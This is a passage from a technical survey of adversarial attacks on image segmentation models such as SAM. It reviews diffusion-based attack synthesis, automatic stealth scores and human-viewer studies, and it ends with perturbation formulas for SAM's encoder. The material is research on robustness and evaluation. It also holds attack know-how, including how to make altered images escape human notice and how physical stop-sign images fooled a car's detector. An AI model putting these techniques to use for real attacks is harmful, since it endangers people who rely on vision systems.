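Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Native Adversarial Synthesis for Enhanced Medical Segmentation Generalization*, go further and find that attack-based perturbations make synthetic training images worse. They argue that it helps to look instead for difficult images that the diffusion model could have produced anyway. The supplementary material to their paper (2026) describes a small network, the Adversariality Miner, that learns to shift the starting noise so that the finished image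 is hard to segment. A penalty keeps the shifted noise close to ordinary random noise, and the reward for difficulty stops growing once the loss reaches 0.5. To train the miner, the team replaces the derivatives through the denoising steps with the same constant as in ASAM.

nnU-Net is a standard medical segmentation model. On polyps, adding ordinary generated pictures to its training data raised its Dice score (the overlap measure behind Dice loss) by 5.1 points, and adding mined pictures raised it by 10.3. Pictures mined against a different model, SwinUNet, still raised nnU-Net's score by 9.0 points. Many of the same pictures seem to be useful for training both models, but these training gains don't measure how often a picture that causes one model to fail also causes the other to fail.

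A trained miner is faster for an attacker than ASAM, because it needs only one extra pass through a small network, while ASAM has to search separately for every photograph. However, the miner produces new pictures to fit a mask and doesn't alter an existing photograph. It also has the same problem with outlines, though the upper limit on the reward may help by removing the incentive to find the pictures that fit their masks worst.

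*Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* (2025) has the opposite aim, which is to make a polyp detector find polyps where there are none. It trains a diffusion model only on background tissue, so that the model has no polyps to copy, and then uses the detector to guide the denoising towards patterns that cause false positives. The same approach might work on SAM 3. A generator trained on images without school buses could produce street scenes while SAM 3's presence score for "yellow school bus" guided the denoising. Any mask that SAM 3 returned for that prompt would almost certainly be wrong, so checking it would not require a hand-drawn outline.

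## Automatic measures of stealth

Papers on adversarial images usually use automatic scores to support the claim that their images look natural. These scores are used to support three different claims, which the papers often fail to distinguish. The claims are that the altered image resembles the original, that it looks like a real photograph whether or not it matches the original, and that it is sharp and pleasant to look at.

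Looking real, resembling the original and having good visual quality are separate properties. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a dog with a photograph of a different dog, the result looks real but doesn't resemble the original. A blurred phone snapshot looks real but has poor quality, and a heavily retouched advertisement is attractive but doesn't look like a plain photograph. Resemblance matters when somebody has the original, such as a dataset owner checking for tampering. Someone who finds the picture online doesn't have the original and can only judge whether the picture looks real.

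| Measure | What it compares | Better | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, mean squared error | Each pixel with the same pixel in the original | Lower | Resemblance |
| SSIM | Small windows with the same windows in the original | Higher | Resemblance |
| LPIPS | A neural network's responses to the two pictures | Lower | Resemblance |
| FID | Statistics of a set of pictures and a set of photographs | Lower | Realism of the whole set |
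| NIMA, MUSIQ, HyperIQA, TReS | Nothing (they predict people's ratings from the picture alone) | Higher | Quality |

None of these tests whether an individual picture passes for a photograph, which is what a natural adversarial image has to do.

### Pixel distance

Let $x_i$ be the colour values of the original, $x'_i$ those of the altered picture, and $n$ their number. The two usual distances are the largest change and the mean squared error (MSE):

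$$L_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|,\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i-x_i)^2$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the MSE on a logarithmic scale, $10\log_{10}(255^2/\mathrm{MSE})$, and higher is better.

The largest change to any colour value can be a misleading measure of stealth. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues show one photograph attacked in four ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, three older noise attacks change no value by more than 0.063, the familiar cap of 16/255. DiffAttack's largest change is 0.84, or 214 levels out of 255, yet the team judges its changes much harder to see. If the boundary between a black cat and a white wall moves by a single pixel, for example, the values along it change by 200 or more, but hardly anyone would notice. This measure also depends on only one of the picture's roughly 150,000 colour values.

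MSE uses all the values but ignores how the changes are arranged. If an attacker raises every red value by 10 and lowers every green and blue value by 10, the picture gets a faint reddish cast and the MSE is 100. If the attacker instead moves each value up or down by 10 at random, the picture looks grainy, but the MSE is still 100. The PSNR, 28.1 decibels, and the largest change are also the same in both cases. Changing one value in a hundred by 100 and leaving the rest alone covers the picture in bright specks, and this also gives an MSE of 100.

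A similar case occurs in real data. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues computed 24 measures for 20 attacks on classifiers, all of which predate diffusion attacks, and collected about 30,000 judgements from computer science students. One attack, WaNet, bends the picture slightly. Its MSE of 45.9 is almost the same as the 45.1 of MI-FGSM, which adds noise. Students who saw the altered picture beside the original noticed WaNet's warp 28.5% of the time, compared with an average of 62.0% for noise attacks of MI-FGSM's type. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), an earlier viewing experiment, also concluded that pixel norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible an attack is.

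### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two pictures window by window. For a window $x$ in the original and the same window $x'$ in the altered picture, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the values in a window, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance of the two windows, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by zero. The score for the picture is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the two pictures are identical.

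SSIM distinguishes the two pictures that MSE could not. In a window with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, the reddish cast changes only the means, so the score stays above 0.99. Random changes of ±10 leave the mean unchanged but add 100 to the variance, which lowers the score to 258.5/358.5, or 0.72. The same noise gives 0.40 in a smooth patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.97 in gravel with a standard deviation of 40. This fits experience, since grain is obvious in a clear sky and nearly invisible in gravel.

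SSIM is almost completely insensitive to changes of colour. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, measured an SSIM of 0.99 for cAdv, an older attack that recolours parts of a picture. Its PSNR was only 20 decibels, which means a typical error of about 25 levels. Viewers in the *SCOOTER* study rated cAdv's pictures among the most obviously altered, although that study attacked a hardened classifier, which may have forced cAdv to use stronger colours.

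SSIM can also be far too strict, which matters more for diffusion attacks. If a generator replaces the blades of grass in a lawn with other, equally plausible blades, the means and variances stay the same, but the covariance drops to about zero. With a standard deviation of 40, the score for such a window is 0.02, even though a viewer without the original would see an ordinary lawn.

*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless relies on SSIM to weigh attack strength against stealth. The attack retrains part of Stable Diffusion on each photograph, adds noise to the photograph for a chosen number of steps, and then removes the noise. As the number of steps rises from 2 to 10, the attack fools the classifier more often and SSIM falls. The paper calls this a trade-off between performance and stealthiness, but strictly it is between performance and resemblance to the original photograph,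 because new grass lowers SSIM whether or not it looks real.

### Learned perceptual distance

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) replaces pixels with the internal responses of a neural network trained to recognise objects. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that such responses match people's judgements of similarity much better than PSNR or SSIM do. In the form given by *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021), the distance is

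$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F^{(i)}_j(x),F^{(i)}_j(x')\big)$$

$F^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$-th normalised feature map at stage $i$ of the network, a grid showing how strongly the network responds to one kind of pattern at each position. The weights $w_{ij}$ come from a large collection of human judgements. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, describes the procedure for the VGG16 network. A program runs both pictures through the network, weights the responses at five layers, takes the differences, averages these over the whole picture and adds up the five results.

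Measured by LPIPS, DiffAttack is barely stealthier than attacks that add ordinary noise. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it scores 0.137, while TI-FGSM and DI-FGSM score 0.139 and 0.143. With Swin-B as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM does slightly better than DiffAttack, at 0.134 against 0.138. Yet Chen and colleagues describe the noise in such pictures as clearly noticeable and their own attack as consistently the least perceptible. Either LPIPS underrates the noise or the difference is smaller than the printed examples suggest, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

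Averaging over the whole picture hides local faults. If the generator deforms one face in a crowd, the damage may cover half a percent of the picture and hardly affect the score, but it is the first thing a person would see. Any of these measures also becomes less reliable when the attack itself uses it. For example, a search set up to keep LPIPS low will tend to find changes that LPIPS is insensitive to, so the published score overstates the stealth.

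### Distance between sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) doesn't pair pictures with their originals at all. A program feeds each picture to Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and takes 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. It summarises the altered pictures by the mean $\mu_a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$ of these numbers, does the same for a set of real photographs, and computes

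$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_a-\mu_r\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

A low FID is not evidence that each altered picture resembles its original, because matching the altered pictures to different originals would leave the score unchanged. It also doesn't show that any single picture looks natural, since a few badly distorted pictures among a thousand hardly change the mean or the covariance of the image features.

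FID values are hard to interpret without a baseline. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack's images scored 62.6, while the untouched photographs scored 57.8 against the same reference set. A thousand images are too few to determine the covariance of the 2,048 image features FID uses, and this inflates the distance even for real photographs. The excess over the baseline was 4.8 for DiffAttack, 8.2 for TI-FGSM and 27.5 for DI-FGSM. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, DiffAttack's excess rose to 15.5, and that of the recolouring attack NCF was lower, at 9.2.

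Studies of image generators give further reasons for caution. *HYPE* (2019) measured how often people mistook each generator's pictures for real ones, and found a rank correlation of −0.03 between that rate and FID, where −1 would be ideal. It covered so few generators that a correlation of −0.61 for a related measure was not statistically significant. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) is much larger, with over 1,000 participants and 207,000 responses. People found pictures from diffusion models the most realistic on nearly every dataset, but FID often ranked them below pictures from older generators. That bias would make FID underrate the realism of diffusion attacks. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) adds that Inception's features are a poor basis for judging pictures unlike those in ImageNet, such as faces.

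*SCOOTER* applied the same formula to adversarial images from six attacks, using features from a newer network, DINOv2. NCF, whose pictures viewers found the easiest to spot, got the best distance, 147. The diffusion attack AdvPP, whose pictures viewers found the hardest to spot, got the worst, 1,865. But the study included only pictures that had fooled the classifier, which left about 2,700 from NCF and about 240 from AdvPP. Small sets inflate the distance, and the order of the other four attacks also mostly follows set size, so differences in set size may explain much of this reversal. A fair comparison would use the same number of pictures from each attack, preferably made from the same photographs.

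### Quality scores without an original

NIMA, MUSIQ, HyperIQA and TReS are networks trained to predict the rating that people would give a picture. NIMA, for example, estimates the share $p_s$ of voters who would give each score $s$ from 1 to 10, and reports the mean:

$$\mathrm{NIMA}=\sum_{s=1}^{10}s\,p_s$$

The other three output a rating directly and differ in network design. Their ratings also depend on the training photographs. MUSIQ has one version trained on AVA, a collection rated for beauty, and another trained on KonIQ-10k, and the two use different scales.

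Pan and colleagues compared ten unrestricted attacks using both kinds of score. Their own attack, SCA, is related to ACA but is faster and uses a more exact inversion and more detailed captions. The table shows three of the ten attacks alongside the original photographs.

| Images | SSIM | LPIPS | NIMA | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 1 | 0 | 5.15 | 82.01 |
| cAdv | 0.99 | 0.27 | 4.97 | 75.12 |
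| ACA | 0.51 | 0.60 | 5.54 | 85.11 |
| SCA | 0.82 | 0.14 | 5.32 | 82.05 |

Of the ten attacks, ACA produces the images that least resemble the originals, as measured by both SSIM and LPIPS. Its images nevertheless score highest of the ten on NIMA and TReS, and higher than the untouched photographs, which suggests that these two scores do not measure naturalness. Pan and colleagues explain that the training collections contain many photographs edited with tools such as Photoshop, so the networks have learned to give higher scores to images that look edited. This may be a drawback for an attacker, because an edited look can reveal that an image has been altered.

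Part of this bonus seems to come from the generator itself. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, original photographs score 4.99 on NIMA, photographs regenerated without an attack by the paper's adapted version of Stable Diffusion score 5.13, and ACA's pictures score 5.38. The ASAM paper uses the same type of quality score, which is weak evidence that people would overlook its changes, because a picture with an obvious error, such as a dog with three ears, could still score well if it were sharp and well lit.

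### How well the scores predict what people notice

Recent attack papers tend to report a mix of these measures. The 2025 preference-alignment paper reports LPIPS, SSIM, NIMA, another quality score called CNN-IQA, and the similarity of the two pictures as measured by CLIP, a network that links images with text. The team concedes that numbers can't fully measure visual consistency, so they also show example images. Bouras and colleagues, in their 2026 work on laser scans, used a measure related to FID and a measure of geometric distortion. Researchers choose these measures largely by custom, and few have checked them against human judgments.

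Liu and colleagues made the most useful check of these measures by having three groups of students look for altered pictures. One group saw each picture beside its original, one saw three unaltered pictures from the same dataset for reference, and one saw no reference. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between each measure and the detection rate, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Beside the original | With similar pictures | No reference |
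|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| MSE | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

PSNR does as well as LPIPS when students see the image beside the original. All the measures do worse without the original, as expected if they measure resemblance to it, but LPIPS loses the least. An attack that applies an Instagram filter is an extreme case. Its MSE is 4,225, about 70 times that of the noise attack FGSM, and students who had the original noticed it 98.6% of the time. In the other two groups, only 33% to 39% flagged it. Filtered photographs are common, so the change is hard to detect without knowing what the image looked like before.

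These correlations were measured mostly on noise, patches and filters, and they are weaker for diffusion attacks. *SCOOTER* compared 15 measures of resemblance, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, with people's ratings of individual pictures shown without the originals. TOPIQ, a trained network that compares a picture with its original, did best on all three diffusion attacks, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA and 0.10 for AdvPP.

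Some of this weakness is due to the design of the test. About 50 people each rated 50 altered pictures per attack, so the roughly 1,100 rated pictures from ACA got little more than two ratings each, and no measure could correlate strongly with such noisy averages. But AdvPP's 241 pictures got about ten ratings each, so a shortage of ratings doesn't explain the weakness there. It is also harder to rank pictures from a single attack than to distinguish a filter from a patch, as the measures in *Hide and Seek* could. The measures may be good enough to sort very different attacks when the viewer has the original, but they are close to useless for predicting which picture from a diffusion attack will escape notice.

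### Scores for segmentation

All these papers score the whole picture, which is reasonable for a classifier but bad for SAM. If an attacker shifts every colour value by 50 levels inside an object that covers 1% of the picture, the MSE is 2,500 inside the object but only 25 over the whole picture. That gives a PSNR of 34 decibels, better than the 28 decibels of the faint reddish cast, even though the object the user wants to select has clearly changed colour.

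An experimenter could avoid this by averaging the same local differences $d_i$ over one region $R$ at a time:

$$D_R=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}d_i$$

The regions would be the inside of the object, the background, and a narrow band along the edge. The difference $d_i$ could be the squared error, or 1 minus the SSIM of the window around pixel $i$. LPIPS would also work if the program averaged the network's responses over each region instead of the whole picture, though responses near the edge always mix the two sides. With separate scores, readers could distinguish an attack that repaints only the background, as the SeamCam generator does, from one that alters the object.

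Object edges need a separate measure because pixel differences are misleading there. A one-pixel shift can produce large pixel differences that people don't notice, and people often miss displacements such as WaNet's warp even with the original beside them. A picture can therefore be stealthy even though the object's outline no longer fits the original mask. A better measure is the distance in pixels between the original outline and one that people draw on the altered picture without seeing SAM's mask. This distance should be reported with the object's size, because the same shift lowers the IoU of a small object much more.

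The contrast across the edge is also worth reporting. It can fall even if the outline stays in place, as in some of the ASAM images. An experimenter could measure it as the difference in average colour between thin strips just inside and just outside the outline. The same scores for photographs redrawn without an attack would provide the baseline.

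## Studies with human viewers

Automatic scores are poor predictors of what people notice, so testing whether an adversarial image looks natural requires human viewers. Many attack papers, including the ASAM paper, report no such test, and the questions viewers answer often differ between the papers that do.

### Choosing between two pictures

In a common test, people see an altered picture beside its original and choose the one that looks more realistic. If they can't tell the difference, they pick the altered one about half the time. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested an attack that shifts pixels slightly. In that study, 93 crowd workers saw each pair for two seconds and picked the altered picture in 47.0% of 2,740 trials. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), Bhattad, Chong and colleagues showed each pair for three seconds. Viewers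 picked the altered picture 47.3% of the time for their recolouring attack, cAdv, and 43.3% of the time for an attack on texture.

If a fraction $d$ of the answers come from viewers who see the alteration and the rest are guesses, the altered picture is preferred in a share $p=(1-d)/2$ of the trials, so $d=1-2p$. Under this assumption, a preference rate of 47.3% means that viewers saw the alteration in about 5% of trials, and a rate of 43.3% means they saw it in about 13%.

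Small tests can't measure such differences. If people give 50 independent answers and half are correct, the 95% interval for the true rate of correct answers is

$$0.5\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}=0.5\pm0.139$$

or about 36% to 64%. At a true rate of 64%, 28% of the answers would come from people who see the alteration. A result of exactly 50% in such a test therefore fails to show detection, but it doesn't show stealth either. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 385 answers, and 2 points takes about 2,400.

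Answers from the same person are also not independent, because some people are suspicious of every image. If each person gives $m$ of the $n$ answers, and answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the $n$ answers carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 50 people, 50 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,500 answers carry about as much information as 420 independent ones.

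In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 participants rated the realism of real traffic signs and of signs altered by three attacks. The study reports an extremely small p-value for the differences between methods, which is good evidence that some methods produce more natural-looking signs than others. It is not evidence that the best method's signs look as natural as real ones, which would require a test designed to show similarity.

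### How SCOOTER tested six attacks

*SCOOTER* tested three colour-based attacks and three diffusion attacks with human viewers. The study recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, under the title "How good are you at detecting modified images?" Participants had to report fluent English and normal colour vision and use a laptop or desktop computer. They earned about £9 an hour.

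Participants first had to identify five colour-vision plates correctly. They then read about filters, recolouring, noise and unnaturally sharp edges, and had to pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Someone guessing at random would have a 7/64 (11%) chance of passing this second check.

In the first experiment, the team invited 128 people and kept 74. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs, five failed attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had technical problems. The published counts for the diffusion experiments don't add up. For DiffAttack, the reported figures are 85 people invited, 50 kept and 56 lost. The screening gives cleaner data, but it also removes people who are bad at spotting edits, so the remaining viewers were probably better at it than the general public.

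Each participant then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time and without the originals for comparison. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants had no time limit and took six to eight seconds per picture on average. Six more pictures served as attention checks and contained either obvious distortions or written instructions to choose a particular answer.

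The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. The team had removed those with watermarks, filters or other features that could make a real photograph look edited. They attacked a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, and showed participants only the pictures that fooled it.

#### Sample size and the equivalence test

The three colour experiments had 61 to 74 participants each. To check whether fewer would be enough, the team drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants from each experiment and recalculated the mean ratings. The means for real photographs had a standard deviation of only 0.026 to 0.036 across subsets, so the team chose 50 participants for the diffusion attacks.

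This method makes the ratings look more stable than they are. Any two subsets of 50 people from a pool of 61 share at least 39 members, so their means can't differ much. Correcting for the overlap gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.07 between independent groups of 50. That is still small compared with the differences the team later found, but it matters for an attack that comes close to passing.

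The same subsets supplied the margin for the equivalence test. The most variable mean for real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92, so the team treated differences of up to 0.2 as negligible. An attack passes if the data support

$$-0.2<\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}<0.2$$

where each $\mu$ is a mean rating. The procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out that real photographs score at least 0.2 higher, and the other that altered ones do. Both have to succeed at the 5% level, which amounts to requiring that the 90% confidence interval for the difference fit between −0.2 and 0.2. A small or noisy study therefore makes passing harder, whereas in an ordinary test it would help an attacker who wanted to report "no significant difference". A statistical model allows for the fact that different participants rated different pictures.

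The margin is reasonable but somewhat arbitrary. It is based on how much average ratings fluctuate, and nobody has shown that a gap of 0.2 doesn't affect whether people act on a suspicion.

### All six attacks failed

The team expected all three diffusion attacks to look more convincing than the colour-based ones. The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier and how people rated the results.

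| Attack | Type | Success (%) | Altered, mean rating | Real, mean rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

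No attack came close to the margin of 0.2, and the expectation about diffusion held only in part. AdvPP, which samples images that the classifier is likely to misclassify and that stay close in content to the original, was clearly the best. But SemAdv, the oldest and crudest of the six, beat DiffAttack and roughly matched ACA. SemAdv only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image at random, up to 1,000 times, until the classifier mislabels it.

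The test of the hypothesis that real photographs score at least 0.2 higher gave a p-value of 1.000 for every attack. The team warns that failing to reject this hypothesis doesn't prove it. But with a result this close to 1, the same test run in the opposite direction would give a p-value close to 0, so the evidence that people noticed the alterations is very strong.

The visible faults differed between attacks. DiffAttack mostly changed edges in the background and often left unnaturally smooth textures or garbled lettering. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed background objects. ACA effectively produced new pictures, with an abstract-looking main object and a less detailed background.

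Participants also trusted the real photographs less when the altered ones were more convincing. The mean rating of real photographs fell from about 1.0 in the DiffAttack experiment to 0.72 with ACA and 0.59 with AdvPP, and participants spent longer on each picture. The team therefore prefers to compare the gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures. ACA does slightly better than SemAdv on that measure, but slightly worse on the rating of altered pictures alone.

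#### Stealth and attack strength

AdvPP's result is less impressive because it fooled the classifier on only 8% of photographs. The study leaves out the other 92%, so the AdvPP pictures it includes may be mainly ones that needed little change.

In a seventh experiment, the team tested GA-DMI-FSA, which builds its images on several surrogate models without access to the target. Its gap was 1.01, the smallest of all, but only 108 of its 2,966 pictures fooled the target. This attack could not have passed the equivalence test even with perfect pictures, because the 90% interval for the gap is roughly 0.7 wide and the allowed range is only 0.4 wide. The interval width is estimated from the published p-values, which imply a standard error of about 0.2. The gap is still large enough to show that people noticed the alterations.

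Across the seven attacks in the team's data, the rank correlation between success rate and the size of the gap is 0.82, so the attacks that fooled the classifier more often also tended to be more visible. This appears to contradict the team's conclusion that an attack's success rate doesn't correlate with its stealth. Seven attacks are very few, but one would expect this pattern if larger changes both fool more classifiers and are easier for viewers to notice.

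The hardened target probably made all the attacks look worse. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) observes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool a robust network reliably. The results for cAdv fit this. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, and in their test cAdv images were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. With the same main settings, cAdv images were among the most obvious in *SCOOTER*, although the longer viewing time, the screening and the different question could also explain much of the difference.

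To check whether the choice of target mattered, the *SCOOTER* team ran the pictures through four undefended classifiers. Within each attack, the number of classifiers that a picture fooled had almost no correlation with its rating (between −0.16 and 0.08). The team takes this as a sign that the results are not specific to one target. But all these pictures contain changes large enough to fool a hardened model. An attacker who targets an undefended model can stop earlier, and only new pictures made that way would show how much harder the changes are to notice. Meta did not train SAM to resist attacks, so an attacker may need only smaller changes than those in this study.

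A full study costs about £215 per attack, so the team also tried OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o as a cheap substitute for people. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to about 89% or more of the pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It was therefore least reliable on the pictures that people also found hardest, which most need testing.

### Signs that only a detector recognises

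In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people on Prolific whether each of a set of generated pictures contained a stop sign, and ran five object detectors on the same pictures. They made the pictures with their Natural Denoising Diffusion attack, which needs no gradients and no original photograph. The attacker types a prompt such as "blue stop sign" or "stop sign with 'hello' on it", so that the generator leaves out something people rely on to recognise a stop sign.

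The table shows the results for one generator, DeepFloyd IF. The detector figures are averages over the five detectors.

| Pictures | Detectors that found a stop sign (%) | People who saw one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Not given | 65 |
| "Stop sign" | 98 | 56 |
| Wrong shape | 66 | 19 |
| Wrong colour | 88 | 11 |
| Wrong text | 88 | 7 |
| Painted pattern | 82 | 25 |
| All four changes | 32 | 8 |

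The study's headline figures, 88% of pictures detected and 93% of people not fooled, come from the row with the wrong text. The 93% is less striking given that 35% of the answers for real stop signs (top row) were also "no". Still, "yes" answers fell sharply, from 56% for ordinary generated signs to 7% for those with the wrong text. People saw only three pictures per prompt, all of which had fooled at least one detector, whereas the detectors processed 50, so the two headline percentages describe different sets of pictures. The effect also depends on the object, since 48% of the answers were still "yes" when the team asked for fire hydrants with a painted pattern.

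*SCOOTER* counts an attack as stealthy if people think the picture is unaltered, while the stop-sign study counts it as stealthy if people don't see the object that the detector finds. In the stop-sign study, a blue square sign with "hello" on it can look completely fake and still count as a success, because participants were never asked whether it looked real. The attacker there also wants the model to find something that people say isn't there, which is the reverse of hiding a pedestrian from a model while keeping the pedestrian obvious to people.

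The detector is also arguably not wrong in every case. A red octagon that says "hello" is not a valid stop sign, but the detector had to choose from a fixed list of objects, and "stop sign" may be the closest. Detecting a stop sign is more clearly an error when the sign has all four changes, but detectors did so for only 32% of those signs.

Sato and colleagues also printed 11 of the pictures and held them in front of a parked Tesla Model 3, which displayed eight of them as stop signs. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 39% to 94%. The team had also chosen the 11 for their high scores with other detectors. The attack was less reliable when the distance changed.

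This kind of attack has no direct equivalent when a user prompts SAM by clicking on an object, because SAM doesn't name what it outlines. SAM 3 also accepts text prompts, so such a picture might make it output a mask for "stop sign" where people see no stop sign.

### Viewers outside a study

The participants in *SCOOTER* knew they were looking for edits, and half of the photographs they rated were altered. People scrolling through pictures online get no such warning and will rarely see an adversarial image. Suppose a person flags 75% of altered pictures and 20% of real ones. If half the pictures are altered, as in the study, 79% of the flagged pictures are altered. If only one picture in a thousand is altered, that share falls to 0.4%, and the person would soon learn to ignore their suspicions. Ratings from warned viewers therefore probably understate how often an attack would go unnoticed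 in ordinary use.

People are also often in a hurry. In a lab experiment, *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) showed participants each picture for two seconds, then gave them ten seconds to rate its artefacts. Participants found the attack that changes the lighting less noticeable than two other attacks. But these viewers, too, knew they were rating artefacts, so the experiment only partly separates the effect of hurry from the effect of being warned. In *SCOOTER*, faster participants did better than slower ones, perhaps because people who see a fault at once don't need to keep looking.

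Viewers who have the original can spot changes much more easily, at least changes of colour. Shifts of position may be harder to see. The attack in *SSTA* (2023) moves pixels in the most prominent part of the picture. More than 20 participants compared its images with the originals for up to 100 seconds each, and in 89% of their answers they said the two were the same. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often people gave the same answer for two identical pictures.

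To separate the effect of an attack from that of the generator, a study also needs to show viewers unattacked images from the same generator. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* reports this comparison for an older type of generator. Crowd workers judged 74.7% of the generator's unattacked images to be real, compared with 74.3% after an attack on the noise and 70.8% after an attack on the style. The generator therefore accounted for most of the images judged fake. The *SCOOTER* team compared attacked images only with unaltered photographs, so their ratings for diffusion attacks combine both effects.

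An average rating covers all the pictures that fooled the classifier, but an attacker who needs only one convincing picture can make a hundred and publish the best.

### No test of segmentation images

No published study seems to have asked people to judge images made to fool a segmentation model, or to say whether an object's outline had moved. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) calculates "perceptibility" from the size of the pixel changes and takes the low values, about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, as a guarantee that people won't notice. That is plausible for such faint noise, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to pictures that a diffusion model has redrawn. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks Against Segmentation Models* (2022) uses "stealthy" partly to mean that the attack is designed to make the wrong segmentation itself less noticeable.

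Two experiments come close to testing where people see an object's outline. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, workers also chose a label for each picture, and 99.2% of the majority votes were correct. Each picture had a single label, such as bedroom or church, so the votes don't measure where people see outlines. The SeamCam team asked people in which of two pictures an animal was harder to find, which measures visibility rather than the outline people see.

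Most viewers in tests of pixel-shifting attacks didn't notice the shifts, so asking people whether a picture looks real won't reveal a displaced outline. If participants trace the object instead, other people have to trace it in the original photograph too, because two people rarely trace the same edge exactly. For example, if two people's outlines of the same unaltered dog have an IoU of 0.95, an IoU of 0.94 between outlines from the original and attacked images isn't evidence that the dog has moved.

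## Transfer experiments on SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3

An attacker who does not know the user's prompt or version of SAM needs an alteration that also works on prompts and models not used to compute it. The attacker may also want to reuse one perturbation on many images, or to attack a specialised model that others built on SAM's encoder. Nearly all the evidence on these four kinds of transfer comes from norm-bounded perturbations, mostly capped at 8/255 or 10/255, so it is only indirect evidence about diffusion-generated images.

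### From one prompt to another

Early attacks targeted SAM's mask. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 to push the mask scores for one click below zero, so that the mask disappeared. The IoU between SAM's masks before and after the attack was 0.05 at that click, but 0.42 at a click elsewhere in the picture. Attacking 100 clicks together lowered the IoU at a click not used in the attack to 0.12, and attacking 400 lowered it to 0.10.

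Adding clicks to the attack helps less when the attacker wants a particular mask. In *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) tried to make SAM return the mask it would give for a different photograph at the same click. When they attacked 100 clicks together, SAM's masks had a mean IoU with the target masks of 0.58 at those clicks and 0.47 at 64 other clicks. The score at the attacked clicks fell as they added more, because all the clicks share the same small budget of pixel changes.

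Zheng and colleagues then left the prompt and the decoder out of the attack and worked on the encoder $\phi$ alone:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_{\text{target}})\|^2$$

Two images with identical embeddings would get the same masks for every prompt. The perturbation is too small to make the embeddings identical, but it brought them close enough to raise the IoU with the target masks to 0.76.

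An attacker who wants any error at all doesn't need a target picture. It is enough to push the embedding away from its clean value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|$$

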